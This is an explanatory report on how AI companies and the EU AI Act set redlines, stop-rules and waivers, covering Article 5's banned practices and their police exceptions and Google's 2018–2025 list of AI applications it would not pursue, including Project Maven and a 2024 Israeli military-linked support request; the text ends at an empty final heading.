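# Redlines and stop-rules in AI product development: how companies write them, who may waive them, and when they are overridden

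## What redlines, stop-rules and waivers are

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) set limits on what they will build, sell and allow. Some limits forbid customers from using the product for certain purposes, such as mass surveillance or weapons development. Others set conditions under which the company will stop training a model or hold back its release. The limits are hardest to keep when keeping them would hurt the business, for example when a large customer wants a forbidden use, a launch date is close, or a rival has already released a similar product.

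A redline is a use, behaviour or product that an organisation says it will not build, sell or permit, whatever the benefit. A stop-rule is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts training, release or service when a stated condition occurs. A waiver is permission, from someone with the authority to give it, to do in one case what a redline or stop-rule forbids. An override is any event in which the forbidden thing goes ahead or the limit stops binding. Some overrides happen through a waiver, but many happen through reinterpretation, rewriting, bypass or non-enforcement.

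### Where companies write their limits

A redline register is the record of an organisation's redlines and stop-rules, with their scope, owners and exceptions. There is no standard published document of that name. The limits usually sit in several places:

- AI principles are short public statements of a company's values, which sometimes name applications it will not pursue.
- A usage policy is the published terms that tell customers what they may not do with a model or service.
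- Contracts with large customers can add to those terms or set them aside. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the customer may use the system for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.
- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for severe risks. It ties model capabilities to required safeguards by means of capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a stop. It may also contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safety duty depend on what rival developers do.

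Many companies also have a release review, which a model or feature is supposed to pass before it reaches users. They often keep the rules for that review internal.

Google is a typical case. Its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* describes content safety policies, a Prohibited Use Policy and a Frontier Safety Framework, each covering a different subject. An employee would have to consult more than one of these, and probably the customer's contract, to find out whether a police department may run a Google model on live camera footage.

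### Limits on uses, on behaviour and on development

Limits on use govern what customers may do. Limits on behaviour govern what the system may do, whoever asks. Limits on development govern when the developer must stop training or withhold a release. One subject can fall under all three. For example, a company can forbid police customers to identify faces in real time, train its model to refuse to name a stranger in a photograph, and decide never to train a face-matching model.

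*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society article on the policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses paired examples to show the difference between redlines on use and redlines on behaviour. A redline on use prohibits people from deploying AI for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. The matching redline on behaviour requires that the system be unable to conduct public surveillance, so an AI agent given a legitimate home-security task would never track the neighbours' movements. For impersonation, the redline on use prohibits people from directing a system to mimic a real person's voice, and the redline on behaviour prohibits the system from claiming to be human.

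The distinction affects when anyone can enforce the limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that a developer can test a capability before release, whereas authorities can enforce limits on uses only after misconduct or harm. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly expects penalties after the fact for forbidden uses, and a mixture of design requirements and later penalties for forbidden behaviour.

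Limits on development are mostly stop-rules. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts 16 signatories and describes the company frameworks that followed, in which crossing a capability threshold triggers actions such as a pause in deployment. OpenAI's framework has a stricter rule, quoted on the campaign page *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA* (the Global Call for AI Red Lines). If a model passes a critical level of ability in cyberattack, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. In 2026, Anthropic removed its own promise to pause.

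### Tests for a good redline

World Economic Forum authors propose three properties for a redline. The first is clarity, meaning that the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning that a violation does severe harm and plainly offends social norms. The third is universality, meaning that the redline applies consistently across contexts, places and times. They add that a useful redline should be hard enough to comply with that a simple output filter would not satisfy it.

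The paper then lists nine candidate redlines on behaviour, several of which fail its own tests. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is about as unacceptable as anything on the list, but it is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation and discrimination fail the universality test because the law on both differs between countries. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without permission, is easier to specify because it consists of identifiable actions. A candidate can meet one test and fail another, so a company that insisted on all three would have a short list that left out some of the worst harms.

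For unclear cases, the OECD article suggests drawing two boundaries, one around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and one around behaviour that is definitely unacceptable. Experts then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The article's example is a ban on "power-seeking", where it is unclear whether the term covers persuasive answers or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task. The article offers a tighter definition, roughly an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. This is easier to test, but it would still cover a good deal of ordinary software maintenance.

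Some proposals aim to make the check mechanical. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) defines a principle that fixes prohibited acts in advance and gives those prohibitions priority over a model's performance or usefulness. In its notation, *V* equals 1 when an action is a serious prohibited act. The executor, the component that carries out actions, must then set *E* to 0 and do nothing. The authors concede that terms such as "harm" and "human control" are too abstract for anyone to determine mechanically whether they apply. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding when *V* equals 1.

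### What a complete entry contains

Policies often state a redline in a single sentence, but a redline in a register needs nine parts to work: the forbidden act, its scope, definitions, the evidence that triggers it, an owner, the person who may waive it, a time limit on any waiver, a log, and a list of people who must be informed.

One proposal that comes close to this is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a set of alternative terms that AI safety researcher Alex Turner drafted for Google before resigning from Google DeepMind. He resigned after Google signed a Pentagon contract for any lawful government purpose, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did not champion the terms. The Framework is therefore not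 a policy in force, but it shows how much drafting one redline can take.

Under its first standard, a company's AI may not form part of a system that picks targets and uses force on them unless a person has appropriate control over every such decision. The standard covers end users who exercise coercive authority over people, including municipal police departments as well as defence ministries. It does not cover general cloud storage. "Force" includes non-lethal force but excludes cyber operations that foreseeably affect only data and networks. The company counts as knowing about a violation if the facts would have led a reasonable person to ask questions and it failed to ask them.

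The owner is a seven-member Review Body of mostly senior research staff, which issues findings but cannot block a contract. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive may proceed against a finding of non-compliance, and must explain the decision in writing within 30 days. The Review Body keeps a durable record of each case. Employees in the relevant AI units receive an annual report with the number of overrides, but the reasons stay under legal privilege. Employees can also ask about the status of a particular deployment. If they learn that leadership overrode a finding, the company may not make continued work on that deployment a condition of their employment. The Framework sets no expiry date for an override, but the Review Body would re-examine each active contract every year.

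The table below illustrates the nine parts with an invented entry on live face identification for police customers.

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Police customers may not use the company's models to identify people from live camera footage in public places. |
| Scope | All police forces and their contractors, whether they buy the service, receive it free, or obtain results from a third party that runs it. |
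| Definitions | "Live" means within one hour of recording. "Identify" means linking a face to a name or an existing record. Software that only blurs faces is outside the entry. |
| Triggering evidence | A contract or sales document that describes the use, usage data that show matching against a watchlist, or a credible report from any person. |
| Owner | The head of product policy, who has no sales target. |
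| Who may waive it | The chief executive alone, in writing, after reading the owner's opinion. |
| Time limit on a waiver | Fourteen days, for one named case. Any extension needs a new decision. |
| Log | Date, customer, reasons and signature, in a record that no one can delete. |
| Who is told | The board within seven days, staff on the product within thirty, and the public through a yearly count. |

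The entries under scope reflect differences between laws. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression organisation, compared the bans on face recognition that US cities have adopted since San Francisco's in 2019. Some cover only a city's purchase or use of the technology. Others also stop officials from using information that a third party obtained with it. Some specify whether a donated system counts, which matters because a gift can bypass public scrutiny.

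Many of the same bans contain exemptions, such as those for missing persons or criminal investigations. Unlike a waiver, an exemption is permission that the drafters write into the rule beforehand. If police ask for a live search for a missing child, the entry above requires the chief executive to sign for that case and the company to record it. Under a general missing-persons exemption, an account manager might approve the search without telling anyone. ARTICLE 19 warns that exemptions "can swallow any rule", and finds that their effect depends greatly on who decides whether they apply, how much discretion those people have, and what safeguards follow.

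### A stop-rule in numbers

Stop-rules often look more exact than redlines because they can contain a number, but the number means little unless the rule also sets how much evidence is enough. Suppose a rule is "Do not release if the failure rate exceeds 1%," where a failure might be an answer that helps a user plan self-harm. Testers can only estimate the true failure rate by counting failures in a sample of tests.

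If a model's true failure rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent tests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 299 tests in a row with probability 0.99^299, or slightly less than 5%, and a model that fails more often would be less likely to do so. Zero failures in 299 tests therefore exclude a rate above 1% at 95% confidence. With 298 tests the chance is slightly above 5%, so 299 is the minimum. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests for the same 1% limit, and a limit of 0.1% with no failures needs 2,995.

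If the launch date is moved up, the team might have time for only 50 runs. If all 50 are clean, solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.058, so the shortened test can rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%. A model that failed 3% of the time, three times the limit, would still pass about 22% of the time.

The rule leaves open whether reviewers must show that the rate exceeds 1% to stop the release, or the product team must show that it is below 1% to proceed. Those 50 runs, if completed without a failure, would permit release under the first reading but not the second. The first reading also makes release easier when less testing is done, which is a weakness in a safety rule when teams face deadlines. A complete stop-rule would therefore state the number of tests, the number of failures allowed, and what happens when testing is incomplete.

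The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Fifty rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to fifty. Deliberate misuse is a further problem because people searching for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) do not pick prompts at random. The OECD article therefore concludes that statistical error bounds are insufficient and that developers need robust behaviour for essentially all inputs, which it doubts developers of current large language models could prove. A 1% rule is better understood as a minimum check on ordinary failures than as evidence that a model will withstand attack.

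### How a limit gives way

Overrides take several forms:

- **Logged waiver:** an authorised person permits one case and records the reasons.
- **Narrow reading:** the company keeps the wording but decides that the case falls outside it.
- **Rewriting:** the company changes or deletes the limit.
- **Release without review:** staff put a model or feature into use before the required check is complete.
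- **Non-enforcement:** the limit remains on paper, but no one acts on violations.
- **Compulsion from outside:** a government, court or other outside power forces the company to drop the limit or act against it.

A company can combine these methods, and they leave different traces. A logged waiver creates a record by design. Anyone who kept the earlier version of a rule can see that it was rewritten. A narrow reading of the rule may leave no trace, because the company can truthfully say that its policy has not changed.

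Loosely drafted limits are easier to read narrowly. *ARES* (2026), a paper on testing language models for unsafe behaviour, reproduces a usage policy that tells customers to comply with applicable laws and lists real-time remote biometric identification as an example of what they must not do. A police customer in a place where the practice is legal could argue that the example does not apply to it. The European Union, by contrast, prohibits certain uses of this kind in legislation. Military limits can also be read narrowly. Experts at a 2025 meeting, summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, expected governments and developers to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is sufficient. They also noted that it is hard to verify whether a human supervisor is reviewing a system's recommendations or only approving them.

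Safeguards against rewriting exist, at least as proposals. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* would require 30 days' notice to staff, with disclosure of the Review Body's unresolved findings, before anyone changed or dissolved it. Budget cuts and unfilled vacancies would count as changes, because leadership could otherwise use them to weaken the body without formally changing it. Participants at The Future Society meeting favoured tamper-proof records of a developer's commitments, made before deployment, so that the developer could not change them later.

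Non-enforcement is harder to fix from inside a company. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) observes that robot makers' self-imposed redlines might not give a strong enough legal basis for holding violators accountable. A contract can provide that basis, but usually only for the parties who signed it.

The Global Call is partly a response to this weakness. The campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025 and urges governments to agree on international redlines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The organisers endorse no specific redline, but their examples include mass surveillance, self-replication and AI control of nuclear launches. A year after the launch, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect complained in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that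 companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

In November 2026 ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris that promises shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration contains no shared risk limits, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French safety group that helps run the Global Call, thought it was too weak. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Global Call's deadline therefore seems likely to pass without the agreement it sought, and for now companies still set most of these limits themselves.

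### Arguments for and against absolute limits

The main argument for an absolute limit is that it resists case-by-case pressure. When a company weighs each request on its merits, the benefit is usually specific and immediate, such as a contract or a launch, while the harm is uncertain and falls on other people. Each exception can look reasonable, and together they can remove the limit. A fixed prohibition takes that decision away from the people under the most pressure to get it wrong. One former researcher at a leading laboratory, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called redlines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

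Another argument concerns credibility. In Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, Turner contends that failing to act at one's own brightest line makes the next commitment worth less, until eventually commitments are worth nothing. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, similarly argue that assessments have real consequences only if "no go" is a possible outcome. They cite the 1988 US ban on lawn darts, which regulators imposed after only a handful of deaths.

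One objection to redlines is that people write them before they know the facts. Another interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried that limits set too early could handicap beneficial development. A third said that the more concrete a redline is, the less it tracks the abstract risk that motivated it. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that lists of forbidden outputs can never be complete, because the possible formulations and contexts are unlimited, and that developers add new redlines only after new harms appear.

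These objections are strongest for capability thresholds, where developers have to choose a number for systems that nobody has built yet. They are weaker for live face identification, whose uses and errors people have studied for years. A waiver procedure is one way to deal with the remaining uncertainty, because it allows exceptions in cases the drafters did not foresee. But it also gives customers and sales teams someone to persuade, so who grants the waiver and who hears about the decision can matter as much as the wording of the redline.

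## The European Union's banned practices and their written exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems across the bloc, sets redlines that no company can waive, whether by internal decision or by contract with a customer. Article 5 has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, and an amendment added two more from 2 December 2026.

The bans apply to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the EU market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that they apply however the system is supplied, whether as a free download or through paid online access. Open-source systems are also covered, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), because the Act's open-source exclusion does not extend to prohibited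 practices.

Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technologies, so the same face-matching model can be legal in one product and illegal in another, depending on who uses it, where, and for what purpose.

### The eight original bans

The table paraphrases the legal text, which RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices* reproduces.

| Practice | Conditions that narrow the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The technique must aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect. It must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. |
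| Exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation count. The tests of material distortion and significant harm apply here too. |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that support a human assessment already grounded in verifiable facts about a crime are outside the ban. |
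| Building face recognition databases by scraping | The scraping must be untargeted, and the images must come from the internet or CCTV. |
| Inferring emotions | The ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, and exempts medical and safety uses. |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer sensitive traits | The traits are race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets is outside the ban, as is some police categorisation. |
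| Identifying people remotely in real time | The ban covers only publicly accessible spaces and law enforcement, and has three exceptions. |

The ban applies only if a practice meets every condition in its row. Suppose a shopping app uses an AI system to create a fake countdown that pushes customers into buying. The technique is deceptive and may well change what people decide. But if the typical customer loses a few euros, it would be hard to call the harm significant, and the app would probably fall outside Article 5. Consumer law might still forbid it, since Article 5 leaves other EU prohibitions in place.

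The word "solely" similarly narrows the ban on crime prediction. A system that scores people on personality alone is illegal, but one that also weighs evidence from an investigation may be legal. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also place several related products outside this ban, including software that predicts where crime will happen and software that predicts administrative offences.

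The ban on inferring emotions depends mostly on where the software is used. An employer may not use software to read employees' moods during meetings, but the ban does not cover a video game that reads its player's face at home.

### When police may identify people live

The most detailed exception concerns live remote biometric identification, for example matching the faces of passers-by against a watchlist. This ban covers only use, so the duty falls on the police force that uses the system. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out that the Act does not prohibit anyone from placing such a system on the market.

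Article 5 permits live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or of a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in an offence listed in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

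Police may use live identification for these purposes only if national law allows it. Each member state decides whether to allow it and for which of the three purposes, and must then write the detailed rules into national law. Member states may also adopt stricter rules.

Suppose police in a country that allows such searches are looking for an abducted child. The ordinary procedure has five steps:

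1. The police force completes an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
2. It sends a reasoned request to a court, or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding.
3. The court or authority decides whether the use is necessary and proportionate, on the basis of objective evidence or clear indications. The permission must keep the period, the area and the people covered to what is strictly necessary.
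4. Police use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. No one may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because of the system's output.
5. Police notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act.

In a duly justified emergency, police may start before getting permission, which they must request without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. They may also register the system late, but the text contains no similar allowance for the rights assessment. If the court or authority refuses permission, police must stop immediately and delete all the data, including results and outputs. That would include any match the system had found, but deletion cannot undo a search or arrest officers have already made.

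Article 5 sets a 24-hour limit for the request but no deadline for the answer, so an emergency use could last more than a day unless national law prevents it.

National authorities must send the Commission annual reports, which include how many requests the courts or authorities decided and what the results were. The Commission then publishes aggregated figures without sensitive operational data.

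This procedure combines an exemption with a case-by-case waiver. It has most of the parts of a complete register entry, and the person who grants the waiver does not work for the organisation that wants it.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, cited by the Future of Privacy Forum, a company that offers one biometric identification system for both law enforcement and national security must still comply with the Act. Article 5 does not restrict a system that serves only an armed force, whatever the system does, so any limit has to come from the developer's own policies, its contract or other law.

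Purely personal use is also outside the Act, as are research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The boundary is less clear for tools that a company builds for itself. Under the guidelines, in-house development or deployment counts as "putting into service" a system, which the Act covers, but according to the think tank's analysis this needs clarification. A product team that tries an emotion-reading tool on its own colleagues could not safely assume the research exclusion applies.

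### The two bans added in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The prohibitions followed a public scandal in which users of Grok, the AI assistant on X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

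The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained neither ban. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the bans came from the negotiating positions of the Council and the Parliament.

Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the bill through Parliament, called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is accurate for apps whose intended purpose is to produce such images. The provider of a general image generator breaks the rule only if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

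For general systems this works much like a stop-rule, because a provider without adequate safeguards may not release the product. But the rule specifies no failure rate. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, list possible safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training and output filters. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. How much reduction is sufficient will depend on the case. The standard should also rise as methods improve, so a safeguard that is adequate this year may not be adequate later.

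Deployers have a narrower duty and break the rule only if they use a system in order to produce the forbidden material. Accidental output does not count, nor does lawful use of a generator whose provider failed to protect it. The recitals exclude cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a person's body from the ban on intimate material. For child abuse material, the regulation recognises lawful work by investigators and safety testers where national law provides a defence.

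The same regulation did not change the start date of the original bans, but it postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay also affects the exceptions, because the Commission expects in its guidelines that most systems exempted from a ban will be high-risk. Until the new date, a police force that lawfully uses live identification must follow the procedure in Article 5, but most of the additional product requirements do not apply.

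### Guidance, fines and enforcement

The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. They became available in all official EU languages on 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities gained the power to enforce the bans four days later, on 2 August.

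The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the same maximum for the two new prohibitions.

Enforcement is divided among different authorities. Ireland's draft law, for example, would give the ban on inferring emotions at work to its Workplace Relations Commission and other bans to its central bank, media regulator and data protection authority. The 2026 regulation centralised part of the work by giving the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms. The office can inspect premises, order access to a system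 and impose daily penalties, and it must publish its decisions, naming the companies.

No case under Article 5 has come to light. A year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement or other regulatory action on them. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* described a dispute over incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the Act's rules, which suggests no Article 5 case had preceded it. The Brussels Times reported that in late November 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban on intimate images.

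The absence of cases is hard to interpret. The ban may be working, with companies withdrawing forbidden products or never building them. But missing or newly appointed authorities would also result in few cases.

### The argument over the exceptions

ARTICLE 19's warning that exemptions can defeat a rule also applies to Article 5. The permitted police purposes include finding suspects, which is ordinary police work, and a force that has installed cameras and software for one lawful search can use them for others. The ban covers only "real-time" identification, so it does not apply to searches of recorded footage. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic analysis, distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones and describes Article 5's restrictive scope as limited.

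Slides published by the Council of the EU on the original 2021 proposal describe the bans as "deliberately narrow to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation". They also present the list as providing legal certainty about what providers and users should not do.

The police exception has a stronger defense. Police will press for live identification when a child is missing or an attack seems imminent, and a total ban might not survive the first such case. If officials then made an informal exception, no one would have to justify or count it. Article 5 at least specifies who must approve the search, and it requires deletion of the data after a refusal and yearly figures. This defense holds only if courts are willing to refuse requests and the published figures are detailed enough to show whether they do.

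The reply does not cover the conditions in the other bans. Under Article 5, a product team needs no one's permission to act on its own conclusion that its app does no "significant harm", or that its crime predictions do not rest "solely" on profiling. The company does not have to publish its reasoning, and a regulator may never examine it unless someone complains.

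## Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, Google published a list of AI applications that it would not design or deploy. No law required the list. Google wrote it, decided how it applied in each case, and deleted it in February 2025.

### Project Maven

The list came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage for its targeting work. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's involvement, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). An open letter to Pichai argued that "Google should not be in the business of war".

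Google confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract. Days later, on 7 June, Pichai published a set of AI principles (Associated Press, *Google rules out using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2018). Google therefore gave up Maven before it had a written rule against such work, and employees rather than a review committee forced the decision.

### The four entries and their qualifying words

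Google's announcement, *AI at Google: our principles*, calls the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven of them are objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias. After these comes a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which has four entries:

1. Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". If there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it, and would add safety constraints.
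2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The entry on overall harm lets Google approve a dangerous product if the company thinks the benefits outweigh the danger, so it is not strictly a redline.

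In the weapons entry, "principal purpose" allows tools with many uses. An image-recognition service used mostly to sort holiday photographs would not count as a weapon even if one customer uploaded drone footage. However, "or implementation" could extend the entry to a general tool that someone has built into a weapon. "Directly facilitate" excludes more distant support, such as logistics or equipment repair. It is unclear whether the entry would have ruled out Maven. A defender could say that the software's principal purpose was to label objects in video, and a critic could answer that labelling objects for a targeting team directly facilitates injury.

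The scope of the surveillance entry depends on which norms count, and Google named no treaty, court or other authority to define them. The entry forbids little if the norms are whatever most governments do in practice, and a good deal more if they come from human rights law. In a September 2024 letter, the digital rights group EFF (2024) tried to hold Google to this entry, citing public reports about the Israeli military's interest in Google's cloud and AI services.

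The entry on international law applies only to a technology's purpose, so it does not rule out a system built for a lawful purpose that a customer later uses unlawfully. It also covers only "widely accepted" principles, which excludes those that major states dispute.

All four entries apply to what Google itself would "design or deploy". When a customer runs a standard Google model on rented servers, it is debatable whether Google or the customer is deploying it.

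The announcement also listed military work Google would continue, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. For technologies with several uses, reviewers were to consider four factors: the primary purpose and likely use, whether the technology was unique or generally available, the scale of its impact, and the nature of Google's involvement. The last factor distinguishes general-purpose tools from custom solutions, which implies that renting a general model to an army is easier to justify than building a system for it.

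### How Google reviewed projects

Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a slide presentation for a Japanese ministry, divides the review into four steps. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes the same sequence.

1. **Intake.** Any employee could request a review. Reviewers also examined a pipeline of new research papers, product ideas and other projects, and identified which principles applied.
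2. **Analysis.** Reviewers assessed the scale of the likely benefits and harms, consulted specialists in fields such as privacy and security, and looked for earlier decisions on similar cases.
3. **Adjustment.** Reviewers recommended technical tests and ways to reduce the risks, sometimes after consulting outside experts. The product team then changed its plans.
4. **Decision.** The central review team decided whether the project should go ahead. If a difficult case could affect several products, a council of senior executives decided instead.

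Google compared its use of past decisions to case law, since each could become a precedent. Decisions were often conditional. In a review of text-to-speech software, reviewers allowed the research to be published with cautionary language and accepted use of the software with the user's consent, but warned that releasing the model openly could lead to malicious use.

The executive council, called the Advanced Technology Review Council, had a rotating membership of senior product, research and business executives, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). In 2018 it endorsed a proposal from Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to organisations, not to offer general-purpose face recognition until the company had worked through technology and policy questions. Google Cloud later built a tightly restricted tool that recognises only celebrities, and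 needed the council's approval to release it. In 2021 the council allowed cautious research on large language models to continue but barred the launch of any such model without a full review, in effect a stop-rule.

Google Cloud also had two committees of its own. One reviewed products, and the other reviewed early proposals to build custom AI for particular customers. The second committee had four senior executives, who all had to agree. In 2019 the product committee decided against a product that would judge whether people are creditworthy, because it could disadvantage women and racial minorities, and it confirmed that decision in 2020. The custom-project committee then turned down many proposals of the same kind. Google Cloud eventually paused all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks, and the pause was still in force in 2021.

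These cases are evidence that the process could stop products with commercial value, although Google is the only source for them. None involved a weapon or a military customer.

Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice the previous number, and describes how the company was moving them into its general system for managing business risks. The update still included the list of four applications, with a note that it "may evolve" as the company's experience deepened.

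### Who could grant an exception

Neither the 2020 slides nor the 2021 report describes a waiver, so there is no published account of who could permit a forbidden application in a particular case. The council is the most likely candidate, because it took the hardest cases and set policy across products. But its published role was to decide whether a project fitted the principles. An executive who wanted a project approved could argue that the weapons entry did not cover it, and would then not need an exception.

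Google described no time limit for a permission, no public count of exceptions and no duty to tell staff about them, all of which a complete register entry would include. The precedents served as an internal log, but outsiders saw only the ones Google chose to describe. The unanimity rule for custom cloud deals was stricter, since a single executive could withhold approval. However, the committee could also escalate a case, and the committee covered only work that went beyond Google's generally available products.

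### The support request of July 2024

In July 2024, while the list was still in force, someone using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help making Gemini, Google's main AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described the request, based on internal documents attached to a whistleblower complaint. Google staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the sender said that the problem had resolved itself.

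The sender's name matches that of someone publicly listed as an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. An anonymous former Google employee filed the complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in August 2025. The former employee alleges that CloudEx was a contractor for the Israeli military, that a Google employee copied on the request worked on the military's account, and that Google breached its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The former employee also connects the footage to operations in Gaza, but cites no specific evidence for this, and argues that Google misled investors because it had repeated the pledges in federal filings.

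Google denies that it violated its principles. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that staff had answered "a general use question" with standard help-desk information and had given no further technical assistance. The account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which Google considered too little for meaningful use.

The spending figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Google's documentation for a related service lists a price of 15 cents a minute for tracking objects in video, after 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage. Gemini may have cost more or less, so this is only a rough estimate. That is very little footage for an army, but enough to test whether the software can find soldiers.

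The weapons and surveillance entries also had no minimum level of use. Google's reply fits better with the four factors for technologies with several uses, which included scale and whether Google was supplying a general tool. On that narrow reading, the request was too small and routine to matter. The case also shows a gap in the review process, because a help request about a standard product would not normally go to the committee that reviewed custom deals.

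The former employee called Google's internal ethics review "robust" in other cases and accused the company of a double standard on Israel. Google and Amazon won a joint $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government in 2021. Google has maintained that its work for the government was not aimed at sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. But in January 2025 The Washington Post reported on an internal document in which an employee warned that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve its requests for more AI capacity.

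The SEC declined to comment on the complaint. Complaints to the agency do not automatically lead to investigations, and no finding has confirmed or rejected this one.

### The removal of the list

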